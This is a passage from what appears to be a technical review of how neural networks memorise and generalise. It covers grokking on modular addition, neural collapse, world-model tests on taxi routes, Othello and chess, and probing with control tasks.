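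Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the amount of training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. It could store some passages word for word, but not most of its training text.

The experiments on real text support this. Models trained on very small sets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training sets outgrew the models' capacity, the models stored less about each passage and predicted new text better. Models trained on the largest sets completed training passages no more often than held-out ones, so their successes came from general knowledge of text. However, Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates, so these results do not cover passages that appear many times in the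 training data.

### What memorising networks do with new images

If a network has only stored cases, nothing in its training determines its answer to a new input. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this by training 20 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. They did this three times, once with the true CIFAR-10 labels, once with random labels, and once with the photographs replaced by random pixels. They then measured how much the copies disagreed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

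$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{m=1}^{20} H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the list of label probabilities from copy $m$, $\bar p$ is the average of the 20 lists, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If every copy assigns probability 1 to the same label, all the terms are zero. If half the copies assign probability 1 to "dog" and the other half assign probability 1 to "truck", each $H(p_m)$ is zero but $H(\bar p)$ is 1 bit, so the divergence is 1 bit.

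With true labels, the copies largely agreed on both training and held-out photographs. With random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs, but on held-out ones they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Across different starting weights, the labels assigned to a new photograph were spread evenly over the ten classes. With random pixels, disagreement on new images was close to the level expected if each copy's top label were independent of the others'.

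This rules out the simple account in which memorising networks all give a new photograph the label of the most similar stored photograph, by a shared measure of similarity. Such networks would agree on new photographs even if the labels were random. Each copy could still use its own measure. With random labels, the copies disagreed on held-out photographs somewhat less often than they would if they chose labels independently, though Attri and Guth do not treat the gap as a formal test. The copies may have learned something in common from the photographs themselves. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained this way do learn properties of the input data, which can help or hurt when they later train on a real task.

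Memorising networks do not store their cases entirely separately either. If they did, the number of passes a network needed to store an example would not depend on the other examples. Attri and Guth found that this number fell as the training set grew, even with random pixels. When batch size and step size were fixed, reaching 95% accuracy on $n$ training examples took roughly $a + b/n$ passes through the training set. The limiting value $a$ was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while $b$ was about 75,000 for all three. For random labels, that is about 59 passes with 3,125 examples and 36 with 50,000. Part of the effect may be a fixed start-up period, because with 108 examples per update, $b/n$ passes come to about 700 updates whatever the size of the training set. For random labels, though, the number of passes also fell when they kept the number of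 updates per pass constant.

### Collapse on training images and on new ones

If the averaging argument is right, neural collapse should occur even when the labels are random. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) report in *Memorization-Dilation*, citing *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, that this happens to training images in large enough networks. Tight clusters of training images are therefore compatible with pure memorisation.

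In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) asked whether the representations of new images also collapse, and defined two versions of test collapse. In strong test collapse, the representation of every new image converges to the point for its correct class. In weak test collapse, it converges to one of the class points, possibly the wrong one. They measured collapse by the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class means, which is zero at full collapse.

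They trained three kinds of classifier on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The ratio for training images also fell close to zero in many settings; one exception was the VGG network on CIFAR-10. The ratio for held-out images never came close to zero under either definition.

This counts against the extreme form of the response-class view, but it isn't surprising. By definition, strong test collapse has to hold for training sets of every size, so a network trained on ten photographs would have to sort all new ones as well as any classifier could. New images of the same class did draw closer together with more data, though they didn't merge. When Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 12,500 photographs to 50,000, the ratio for held-out images fell, while the ratio for training images rose. They caution that any classifier that improves on new images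 will probably show some reduction in the held-out ratio.

Storing exceptions can interfere with this grouping. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to tell two classes apart after corrupting between 2.5% and 40% of the labels. To fit a corrupted label, a network has to move that image's representation away from those of similar images. The further it moved these images from the held-out images of their true class, the more spread out the representations of held-out images became. With the usual loss, this relation was nearly linear as long as memorisation was not too high.

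Complete collapse would also hinder later learning. Suppose a network learns only to distinguish animals from objects, with five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in each group, and then maps every new image to one of two points. No classifier using those representations could identify the original class more than 20% of the time. In a similar experiment with eight of the classes, Hui and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the two groups and then retrained them to identify the individual classes. The more the representations of the training images had collapsed before retraining, the worse the networks performed afterwards.

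### Stored cases with a good measure of similarity

A network that stores particular cases can still succeed on held-out inputs, because it can respond to a new input by finding similar stored ones. In *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks*, Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026) studied a network that works roughly this way, an associative memory that stores pairs of cues and targets directly instead of learning by gradient descent. Given a cue, the network combines the stored targets, and the weight of each target grows exponentially with how well its pair matches the network's current state.

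In one experiment, the cues were short requests to a digital assistant and the targets were 150 intents, such as wanting to improve a credit score. An encoder turned each request into 128 binary values. The normal encoder used the words and letter sequences in the request, so similar requests got similar codes. Agliari and colleagues then replaced it with a text-blind encoder, which gave every request an unrelated random code. The table shows how often the network produced the right intent, where chance is 0.0067.

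| Encoder | Stored requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the text | 0.717 | 0.584 |
| Text-blind | 0.349 | 0.008 |

With the text-blind encoder, accuracy halved on stored requests and fell almost to chance on new ones. The storage method was the same, so success on new inputs depended entirely on whether the encoder placed requests with the same intent near each other. In another experiment, the network matched immune-cell receptors to the molecules they bind. It was right on 99.7% of stored receptors but only 11–14% of new ones, which was still well above chance.

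The text-based network correctly identified the intent of 58% of new requests without learning any rule for what the requests in a class have in common. A deep classifier could in principle work similarly, with its early layers encoding inputs and its later layers storing cases. Accuracy on unseen inputs can distinguish a general rule from stored cases only if similarity between inputs does not help predict the answer.

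### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Modular addition meets that condition. It works like adding hours on a clock, so on a 113-hour clock, 50 + 70 = 120 wraps around to 7. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ ordered pairs of numbers and 113 possible answers. For any given answer, each first number has exactly one second number that produces it, so each answer defines a response class of 113 pairs.

The network receives the two numbers as arbitrary tokens, with nothing to mark 7 as close to 8. Two different pairs with the same first number, or the same second number, always have different answers. Two pairs in the same class share no numbers unless one is the reverse of the other. A store of past pairs that chose answers by matching tokens would therefore give the wrong answer every time, except when it held the new pair in reverse order.

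In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, or about 34 from each class. It soon got all the training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, as a memorising network would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose steeply to almost 100%, a late jump known as *grokking*.

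Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule that the network had learned. It places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For a whole number $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The first part of the network turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The middle part multiplies these together. If $u$ is the angle for $a$ and $v$ is the angle for $b$, it uses the identities

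$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u \cos v + \cos u \sin v$$

Since $u + v = w_k(a+b)$, these two features depend only on the sum. They also take the same value for 7 and for 120, because adding 113 to the sum turns the angle through $k$ full circles. All 113 pairs in a class therefore share them, whether or not the pair was in the training set. The last part of the network gives each possible answer $c$ the score

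$$\sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

with a weight for each $k$. Every cosine in this sum equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

A single value of $k$ would leave very little margin, since the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Wrong answers that score well on one of them tend to score badly on the others. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 away from it, would score 2.59.

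Interventions confirmed that the network relied on these features. The final step computes its scores almost entirely from ten directions in the representation, a sine and a cosine for each $k$. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything else, the loss fell by half. When they removed only those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

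### Members of a class still differ inside the network

The pairs in a class do not have identical representations, even after the network has learned the rule. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed a simpler network with one hidden layer and a clock of 23 hours. Each hidden unit adds one cosine for each input number, with a shift $\phi$ of its own:

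$$\cos(\omega x + \phi) + \cos(\omega y + \phi) = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\omega(x+y)}{2} + \phi\right)$$

The unit's activity depends on both the sum of the two numbers and the difference between them, so 3 + 4 and 0 + 7 produce different activity. The network computes the sum only in the final step, by combining many units with different shifts, which He and colleagues describe as a majority vote.

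The vote leaves traces of the particular pair. He and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of the network, the score of each answer $j$ is proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[\,j = x+y\,] + \frac{p}{4}\big([\,j = 2x\,] + [\,j = 2y\,]\big)$$

where $p$ is the number of hours, all sums are on the clock, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 4 on the 23-hour clock, the right answer gets 10.5, the answers 6 and 8 get 4.75, and all others get −1. For 0 + 7, the runners-up are 0 and 14. The network gives both pairs the same answer because training makes the scores large enough for the winner to take nearly all the probability. It groups inputs in the sense that its last step treats them alike, and not in the sense that it has merged them.

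The features that depend only on the sum also arrange the classes in a geometry that can be compared with neural collapse, with each class's position given by its sines and cosines. If the five values of $k$ in Nanda and colleagues' network are weighted equally, the cosine between two classes depends on how far apart their sums are, and reaches 0.52 for sums 16 apart. This arrangement is not in the labels, because one-hot labels make all 113 answers equally different. The network of He and colleagues used all 11 possible values of $k$ about equally. With equal weights, the cosine between any two classes is $-1/22$, which is exactly the equal spacing of neural collapse with 23 classes. The same arithmetical rule can therefore give either geometry, and equal spacing does not show that a network has learned only the labels.

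### How the rule replaces the stored cases

The network starts developing a general rule long before its accuracy on held-out pairs jumps. Nanda and colleagues tested copies of the network saved at different points in training. They measured how well each copy did using only the five key values of $k$, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. Up to about pass 1,400, the network stored the training pairs and made no use of the key values. From then until pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, but its accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed, so judging by its answers it still seemed to be only memorising. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the stored answers faded and accuracy on held-out pairs jumped.

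Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters, appears to drive the change. Without it or a similar penalty, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation that Vikrant Varma and others proposed in 2023. A network can produce the right answers from stored cases or from the rule, but it can use smaller parameters with the rule, so the penalty gradually pushes it towards the rule. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too small a dataset.

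He and colleagues divide the process into three stages. In the first, reducing the loss dominates, and the network fits the training pairs with a messy mixture of values of $k$ in each hidden unit. In the second, weight decay removes most of the mixture while the strongest value in each unit keeps growing, and the loss on held-out pairs falls sharply. In the third, weight decay dominates and slowly removes the remaining errors. During the first stage, the network gets some held-out pairs right, but only those whose reversed form was in the training set. These pairs are not really new to the network, because it adds the codes of the two numbers and so can't tell 3 + 4 from 4 + 3.

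Memorisation doesn't have to come first. Song and Ye describe grokking as a race between two processes, which they timed separately on modular division. They measured how long a network takes to fit random labels and how long it takes to do well on held-out pairs. The time to memorise depended on the share $f$ of the network's capacity that the labels would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f}$$

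With a clock of 113 hours and half of the pairs for training, storing the answers takes about 43,300 bits, which would fill a network with about 55,000 parameters. A network twice that size would need about 3,100 passes to memorise them, and one ten times that size only about 37. Small networks therefore learned the general solution before they could memorise, and their accuracy on held-out pairs rose with no delay, even when they had capacity to spare. Larger networks memorised first and grokked later. The size at which memorising took as long as learning the general solution tracked the size at which grokking began, though not exactly. Song and Ye also predicted that above about 168 hours, no size of network would grok consistently. With 197 and 199 hours, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

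These results differ from those of Morris and colleagues, whose language models began to generalise only when their capacity was full. The tasks also differ, since ordinary text has no short rule like the one that covers all of modular division.

None of this explains why training arrives at sines and cosines rather than some other rule. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that an earlier theoretical analysis had to assume from the start that sines and cosines are relevant to modular addition. It instead tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data, by working out which statistics affect the gradient most.

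Researchers also disagree about whether grouping by class causes grokking. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) attributes the late improvement to a fall in the variance within each class, measured over all possible inputs and not just the training set. Its proof gives an upper limit on the error for new inputs, and the limit drops as this variance shrinks. But this shows only that tighter classes are enough for good accuracy, and other arrangements might work as well. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested whether neural collapse is needed by training some networks with an added push towards it and others with a push away from it. Both groups did equally well on new inputs. Pushing networks away from flat solutions, in which small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, did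 delay success.

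## Whether different routes to the same situation are treated alike

Two taxi rides can reach the same corner by different streets, and two games of Othello can reach the same board with the same moves in a different order. A network that represents the situation should make the same predictions after either route, but one that stores sequences or relies on the last few moves may not. Long routes rarely repeat, so comparing predictions across them also tests how a network handles new inputs.

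### Equivalent histories

The tests build on Nerode equivalence, which groups strings by the continuations allowed after them. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a string of 0s and 1s is valid if it contains an even number of 1s. Strings then fall into two classes, those with an even number of 1s and those with an odd number. The strings 11 and 0000 are equivalent because any continuation that makes one valid also makes the other valid.

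For a given set of strings, two opening sequences belong to the same class if exactly the same continuations turn them into members of the set. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a machine with finitely many states can recognise the set exactly when there are finitely many of these classes. The smallest such machine has one state per class, so any two of its states differ in which continuations they allow.

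In 2024, Vafa and colleagues divided continuations into two groups. The *interior* of a pair of states contains every continuation that is allowed after both. The *boundary* contains the continuations that are allowed after one state but, after the other, are legal only until their last step. On the five-position line, the single moves L, S and R are all in the interior of positions 2 and 4. RR is on the boundary, because a walker can step right twice from position 2 but only once from position 4.

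The interior, the set of continuations that cannot tell two situations apart, can be enormous. Vafa and colleagues show two boards from their disk-dropping game that have the same legal next moves. A continuation of four moves can distinguish them, but about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves cannot. A test of next moves alone would miss a network that confuses these boards.

### Compression and distinction

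A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the researchers count a continuation as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

*Compression precision* measures whether a network treats two routes to the same state alike. To compute it, researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after one route, then check whether the network gives every token in them a high enough probability after the other. The pair of routes scores 1 if every token passes and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is the average over many pairs. Sampling more continuations could lower a pair's score but not raise it, so the measured score is an upper limit.

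For routes to different states, there are two *distinction* scores. Let $B$ be the true boundary and $D$ the set of all continuations that are allowed after the first state but not the second. Let $B_m$ and $D_m$ be the same sets according to the network. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is low when the network misses real differences between states, and precision is low when it treats identical states as different. In the disk-dropping game, a model that always gives the seven columns equal probability has a recall of zero.

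### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns in eight compass directions. A state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million states.

One network was trained on the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides, another on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. All three chose a legal turn almost every time, and 97% of the routes the first network produced between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

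The table compares the networks. The researchers created detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with a random legal one, then checked whether the network still completed a valid ride.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a location probe | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
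| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid rides, 1% of turns replaced | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid rides, 10% replaced | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides, 75% replaced | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The first two networks may have scored low on compression partly because the inputs were unfamiliar. The test routes came from random walks, and these networks had trained only on efficient routes. Unfamiliarity does not explain the result for the random-walk network, which had trained on such routes. In a random walk, the future depends only on the taxi's position, its destination and the number of moves so far, and the two routes in each test pair had the same length. A perfect predictor would therefore give exactly the same probabilities after both, so the routes belong to the same response class even if the response is the whole future.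 The network still failed on half the pairs.

The test is strict, since a single token below 1% in any of 30 continuations fails a pair. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, the random-walk network scored 100%. In a separate set of runs, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised its score from 0.46 to 0.79. At 0.0001% the score reached 0.99, but so many continuations then counted as allowed that its distinction recall was only 0.11.

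The researchers also drew the street map implied by each network's rides. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When they added random errors to correct rides at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

Later work on the taxi data reports higher compression scores. Teoh and colleagues trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one, and compression rose to 0.65. When they also trained the transformer to make its own next representation predictable, compression rose to 0.71, and the share of rides that were valid with 75% detours rose from 85% to 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several tokens ahead also improves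 compression, although Teoh and colleagues found no gain from this (0.64).

The 2024 paper also tested eight general language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a fully specified arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21, and the highest compression precision among the eight was 0.53. These models are now several generations old, so the scores don't show how current models would perform.

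### Inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the representations of rides that had reached it and subtracted the overall average to get a code for that intersection. With these codes, they could identify the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. The network also used the codes. When the researchers subtracted the code for the true location and added the code for another, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new location.

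They then repeated the compression test on 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the representations of both routes encoded the correct intersection at the point where the routes met. The failures came later in the ride. The signal for the current location weakened, especially when a taxi had made many moves but was still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. The codes for thousands of intersections overlap in a few hundred dimensions, so when the correct signal is weak, another intersection's code can outweigh it. The network may then allow a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's true location.

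Moving the destination further away, with the routes unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. Adding the correct intersection's code after every move raised the score from 0.524 to 0.691. So a low score doesn't mean that the network failed to register that two routes had reached the same place.

However, the network does not treat the routes entirely alike. From the meeting point on, both rides have the same moves, positions and destination, so a network that used only these would allow a given continuation after both routes or after neither. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network computes its location partly from the codes for earlier positions, which differ between the routes. This may be how the difference persists.

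The networks trained on efficient routes had much worse maps. The same method reached 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17.1% in the one trained with traffic.

### Teaching random labels

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the state when it learns something new. In their test, called an *inductive bias probe*, all sequences that lead to the same state share a random label of 0 or 1. For each of 100 different sets of labels, they trained a fresh copy of the original network on 100 labelled sequences. They then compared the predictions for pairs of held-out sequences across all the runs.

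The training labels may not settle the label of a held-out state, so the researchers do not mark predictions right or wrong. They check whether two sequences get the same prediction. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction for sequence $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ the state that $x$ leads to. The two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')]$$

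$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')]$$

R-IB (respecting state) measures how well a network gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same state. D-IB (distinguishing state) measures how well it gives different labels to sequences that lead to different states. Random labels for two different states match half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. A network needs to score well on both, because one that gives every sequence the same label has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

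The experiments covered a transformer and four networks that carry a running summary forward as they read: a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, and two newer designs, Mamba and Mamba-2. On the five-position line, all five always chose a legal next move. The transformer scored 0.483 for R-IB and 0.677 for D-IB, the lowest of the five on both. The LSTM scored highest, with 0.782 and 0.921. For comparison, a transformer that learned the labels from random starting parameters scored 0.268 and 0.742. Scores were higher on shorter lines.

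In Othello, the transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB. Starting from random parameters instead, it scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make it more likely to give the same label to two routes to the same board, but did make it more likely to give the same label to different boards. D-IB fell in the other four networks too, although their R-IB rose.

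The Othello test was hard and rather narrow. It used 210 ten-move openings, all with the same moves in different orders, so that networks could not identify a board just from which moves had occurred. The original training clearly helped on other tasks. A transformer that had learned to predict moves judged which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters. The network must have learned something useful about the board, even though it did not reliably apply a random label learned for one route to other routes to the same board.

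### Different boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. When they trained a network to draw the board from a list of moves, it often got some squares wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves.

To test whether networks group states by their legal next moves, Vafa and colleagues split the D-IB score in two. One score covers pairs of different states with the same legal next moves, and the other covers pairs whose legal next moves differ. If a network groups states this way, the first score should be lower. The transformer scored 0.458 and 0.625 in Othello, and 0.626 and 0.710 on the line. The other four networks showed the same pattern on both tasks, and the paper reports that every gap was statistically significant.

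The scores are easier to interpret as agreement above chance, which is R-IB for sequences that lead to the same state and 1 − D-IB for sequences that lead to different states. Vafa and colleagues also compare these two quantities as a ratio. For each task, a network that grouped sequences perfectly by state would score 1, 0 and 0 across the three columns, and one that grouped them perfectly by legal moves would score 1, 1 and 0.

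| Network | Line: same position | Line: different position, same moves | Line: different moves | Othello: same board | Othello: different board, same moves | Othello: different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
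| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

No network matches either pattern. On the line, the LSTM is much closer to grouping by position than by legal moves. In Othello, agreement between different boards with the same legal moves is closer to agreement between identical boards, so the evidence for grouping by legal moves is stronger there. But every network still agreed more often when two routes led to the same board.

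The comparison has no untrained baseline, so some of the gap could come from similarities between the inputs. On the line, positions with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, counting each pair once, while positions with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that represented nearby positions in similar ways would also show a gap. Comparing only neighbouring positions, such as the pair 2 and 3 with the pair 1 and 2, would remove this problem. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also have other things in common.

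### Evidence for response classes

The taxi network offers separate evidence that networks group states by legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted its intersections into 104 groups by which turns are legal. For 91% of intersections, the code was more similar to its own group's average than to any other group's. Intersections close together on the map also had similar codes, but this effect was weaker, so closeness probably does not explain the grouping.

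During training, a smaller taxi network's codes indicated which turns were legal before they reliably separated one intersection from another. The network seems to have first grouped intersections by legal turns and then learned the differences within each group, while mostly keeping the groups. Keeping them helps because if the network mistakes one intersection for another with the same legal turns, its next turn will still be legal.

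This supports a modest version of the response-class view, in which shared responses affect how close two states are but don't merge them. It also fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that the bias towards the next-token partition in Othello comes from the direct part of the gradient.

### Evidence for local rules

The networks may instead have many rules that each work only in certain circumstances, rather than states or response classes. Vafa and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits, which predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. But Kepler could predict orbits without a theory of force, so the original task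 may not have required one.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for similar weaknesses in 24 transformers trained on chess games. They had each network play against a program that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. A network trained on ten million random games almost always made legal moves on ordinary test games, but it made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent.

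In another version of the experiment, the training target was an equal probability for every legal move, rather than the single next move from the training game. This makes the next-token partition an explicit goal of training, since positions with the same legal moves now have the same target. Yet the networks became less reliable in most of the tests. With ten million random games, the share of games with an illegal move rose from 97% to 99% against the hostile opponent, and from 17% to 90% against an opponent that played the legal moves the network ranked highest.

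Many of these failures began suddenly when games passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the networks lack a representation of the board that is independent of game length. A simpler explanation may be that networks of this design learn a separate code for each place in a sequence, and these networks had no training on the later places.

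Another set of networks had to report the board as well as predict moves, which made almost no difference to their reliability. The researchers also tried an opponent that chose moves to confuse the board probe. In networks trained on the larger datasets, 81–98% of the resulting illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe recovered. These networks seem to have information about the board but choose their moves by other rules. However, the probe read only the last layer, and earlier layers may already have used the board.

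The case for local rules is weaker in Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier studies as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to work out the legal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that probes on OthelloGPT could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and playing out of turn. This is more detail than a split into legal and illegal moves, but probes alone do not show that the network uses it.

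### Evidence for narrow training data

Much of the failure to treat routes alike may come from the training data. In the 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues compared two Othello transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on randomly generated games. Compression precision was 0.00 for the championship network and 0.98 for the random-game network. When they replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of games without an illegal move, while the random-game network completed 97%. Strong players avoid bad moves, so championship games give a network little chance to learn the difference between a bad move and an illegal one.

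Balogh and Jelasity found a similar effect in a network they trained on 16 million human chess games. Against their hostile opponent, the network made an illegal move in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves, 48 percentage points more than in games that began with ten moves from the training data.

Network size seems to matter less. Beckmann and colleagues compared the random-walk taxi network, whose representations have 1,600 dimensions, with a 384-dimension version. The two networks had nearly identical compression scores, 0.524 and 0.523, and the smaller one did better on detours.

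*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained one transformer on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost two trapped discs change colour. Many lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The network represented most of the board the same way for both games, and its representations differed most for the squares whose contents were most likely to differ. In the last layer, this likelihood explained 95% of the variation in how much the representations differed.

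In another mixture, the variant removed trapped discs from the board. Few lists of moves are legal in both of these games. By the tenth move, only about 19 out of 20 million random games of the variant would still be legal in ordinary Othello. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network such lists, a probe in the fifth layer recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. The network had represented both boards in mixtures where its predictions often depended on both. In this mixture they almost never did, and the network mostly dropped the variant's board.

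The effect of narrow data is hard to separate from the effect of responses, because the training data determine how often a distinction between two states affects a prediction, and so how much training favours keeping it. Random games and random walks reach unusual situations in which more of these distinctions affect predictions.

Chawla and colleagues also mixed ordinary Othello with a copy that had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares, so the same board had two unrelated descriptions. The directions that encoded the board in the two games had almost no similarity before rotation (0.03) but matched almost perfectly after it (0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomised directions). The network had learned the same arrangement twice, in different directions. Both views can explain this, because scrambling the names doesn't change the relations between boards or the relations between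 sets of legal moves.

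## Which layers hold properties of the input, which hold the response, and which are used

Probes have recovered Othello boards, taxi locations and probability distributions over hidden states from trained networks. But a probe may succeed because it has learned to compute the answer itself, and even if the network computed the answer, its later layers may not use it.

Braun and colleagues describe an easy way to build a network containing information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. The method adds hidden units to a trained network, with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The new units respond to the input, so a probe might read the brightness of a photograph from them. But the next layer multiplies their activity by zero, so the network's outputs stay exactly the same.

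### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on the first problem. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or adjective, from the representations of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. For comparison, they invented a *control task* in which every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that it keeps in all sentences. If "dog" has tag 17, the right answer is 17 wherever "dog" appears. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is

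$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe was 97.2% correct on parts of speech and 71.2% correct on the random tags, a difference (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Since the larger probe could memorise random tags almost as well as it identified parts of speech, its success is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking its hidden layer raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

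Selectivity can also change which layer seems to hold a property. The table gives the linear probe's results in percent.

| Representation | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes predict parts of speech most accurately from ELMo's first layer, and they do hardly better on the second layer than on an untrained network. But a probe can often guess a word's part of speech just by identifying the word, which is easier near the input. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the second layer gives the probe less access to word identity, so the probe's accuracy there depends more on what ELMo has learned about grammar.

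*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks may be trivial and unlike real language. A lookup table with no learned parameters could solve one by storing the tag of every word in the training data and guessing the most common tag for the rest. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags depends only on the probe, because accuracy on them fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random model instead of a trained one. In Hewitt and Liang's results, too, the same kind of probe's accuracy on random tags varied by layer. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. Even high selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

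### Swapping Texas for California

Interventions test use more directly. The simplest is *steering*, which adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to a representation while the network is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

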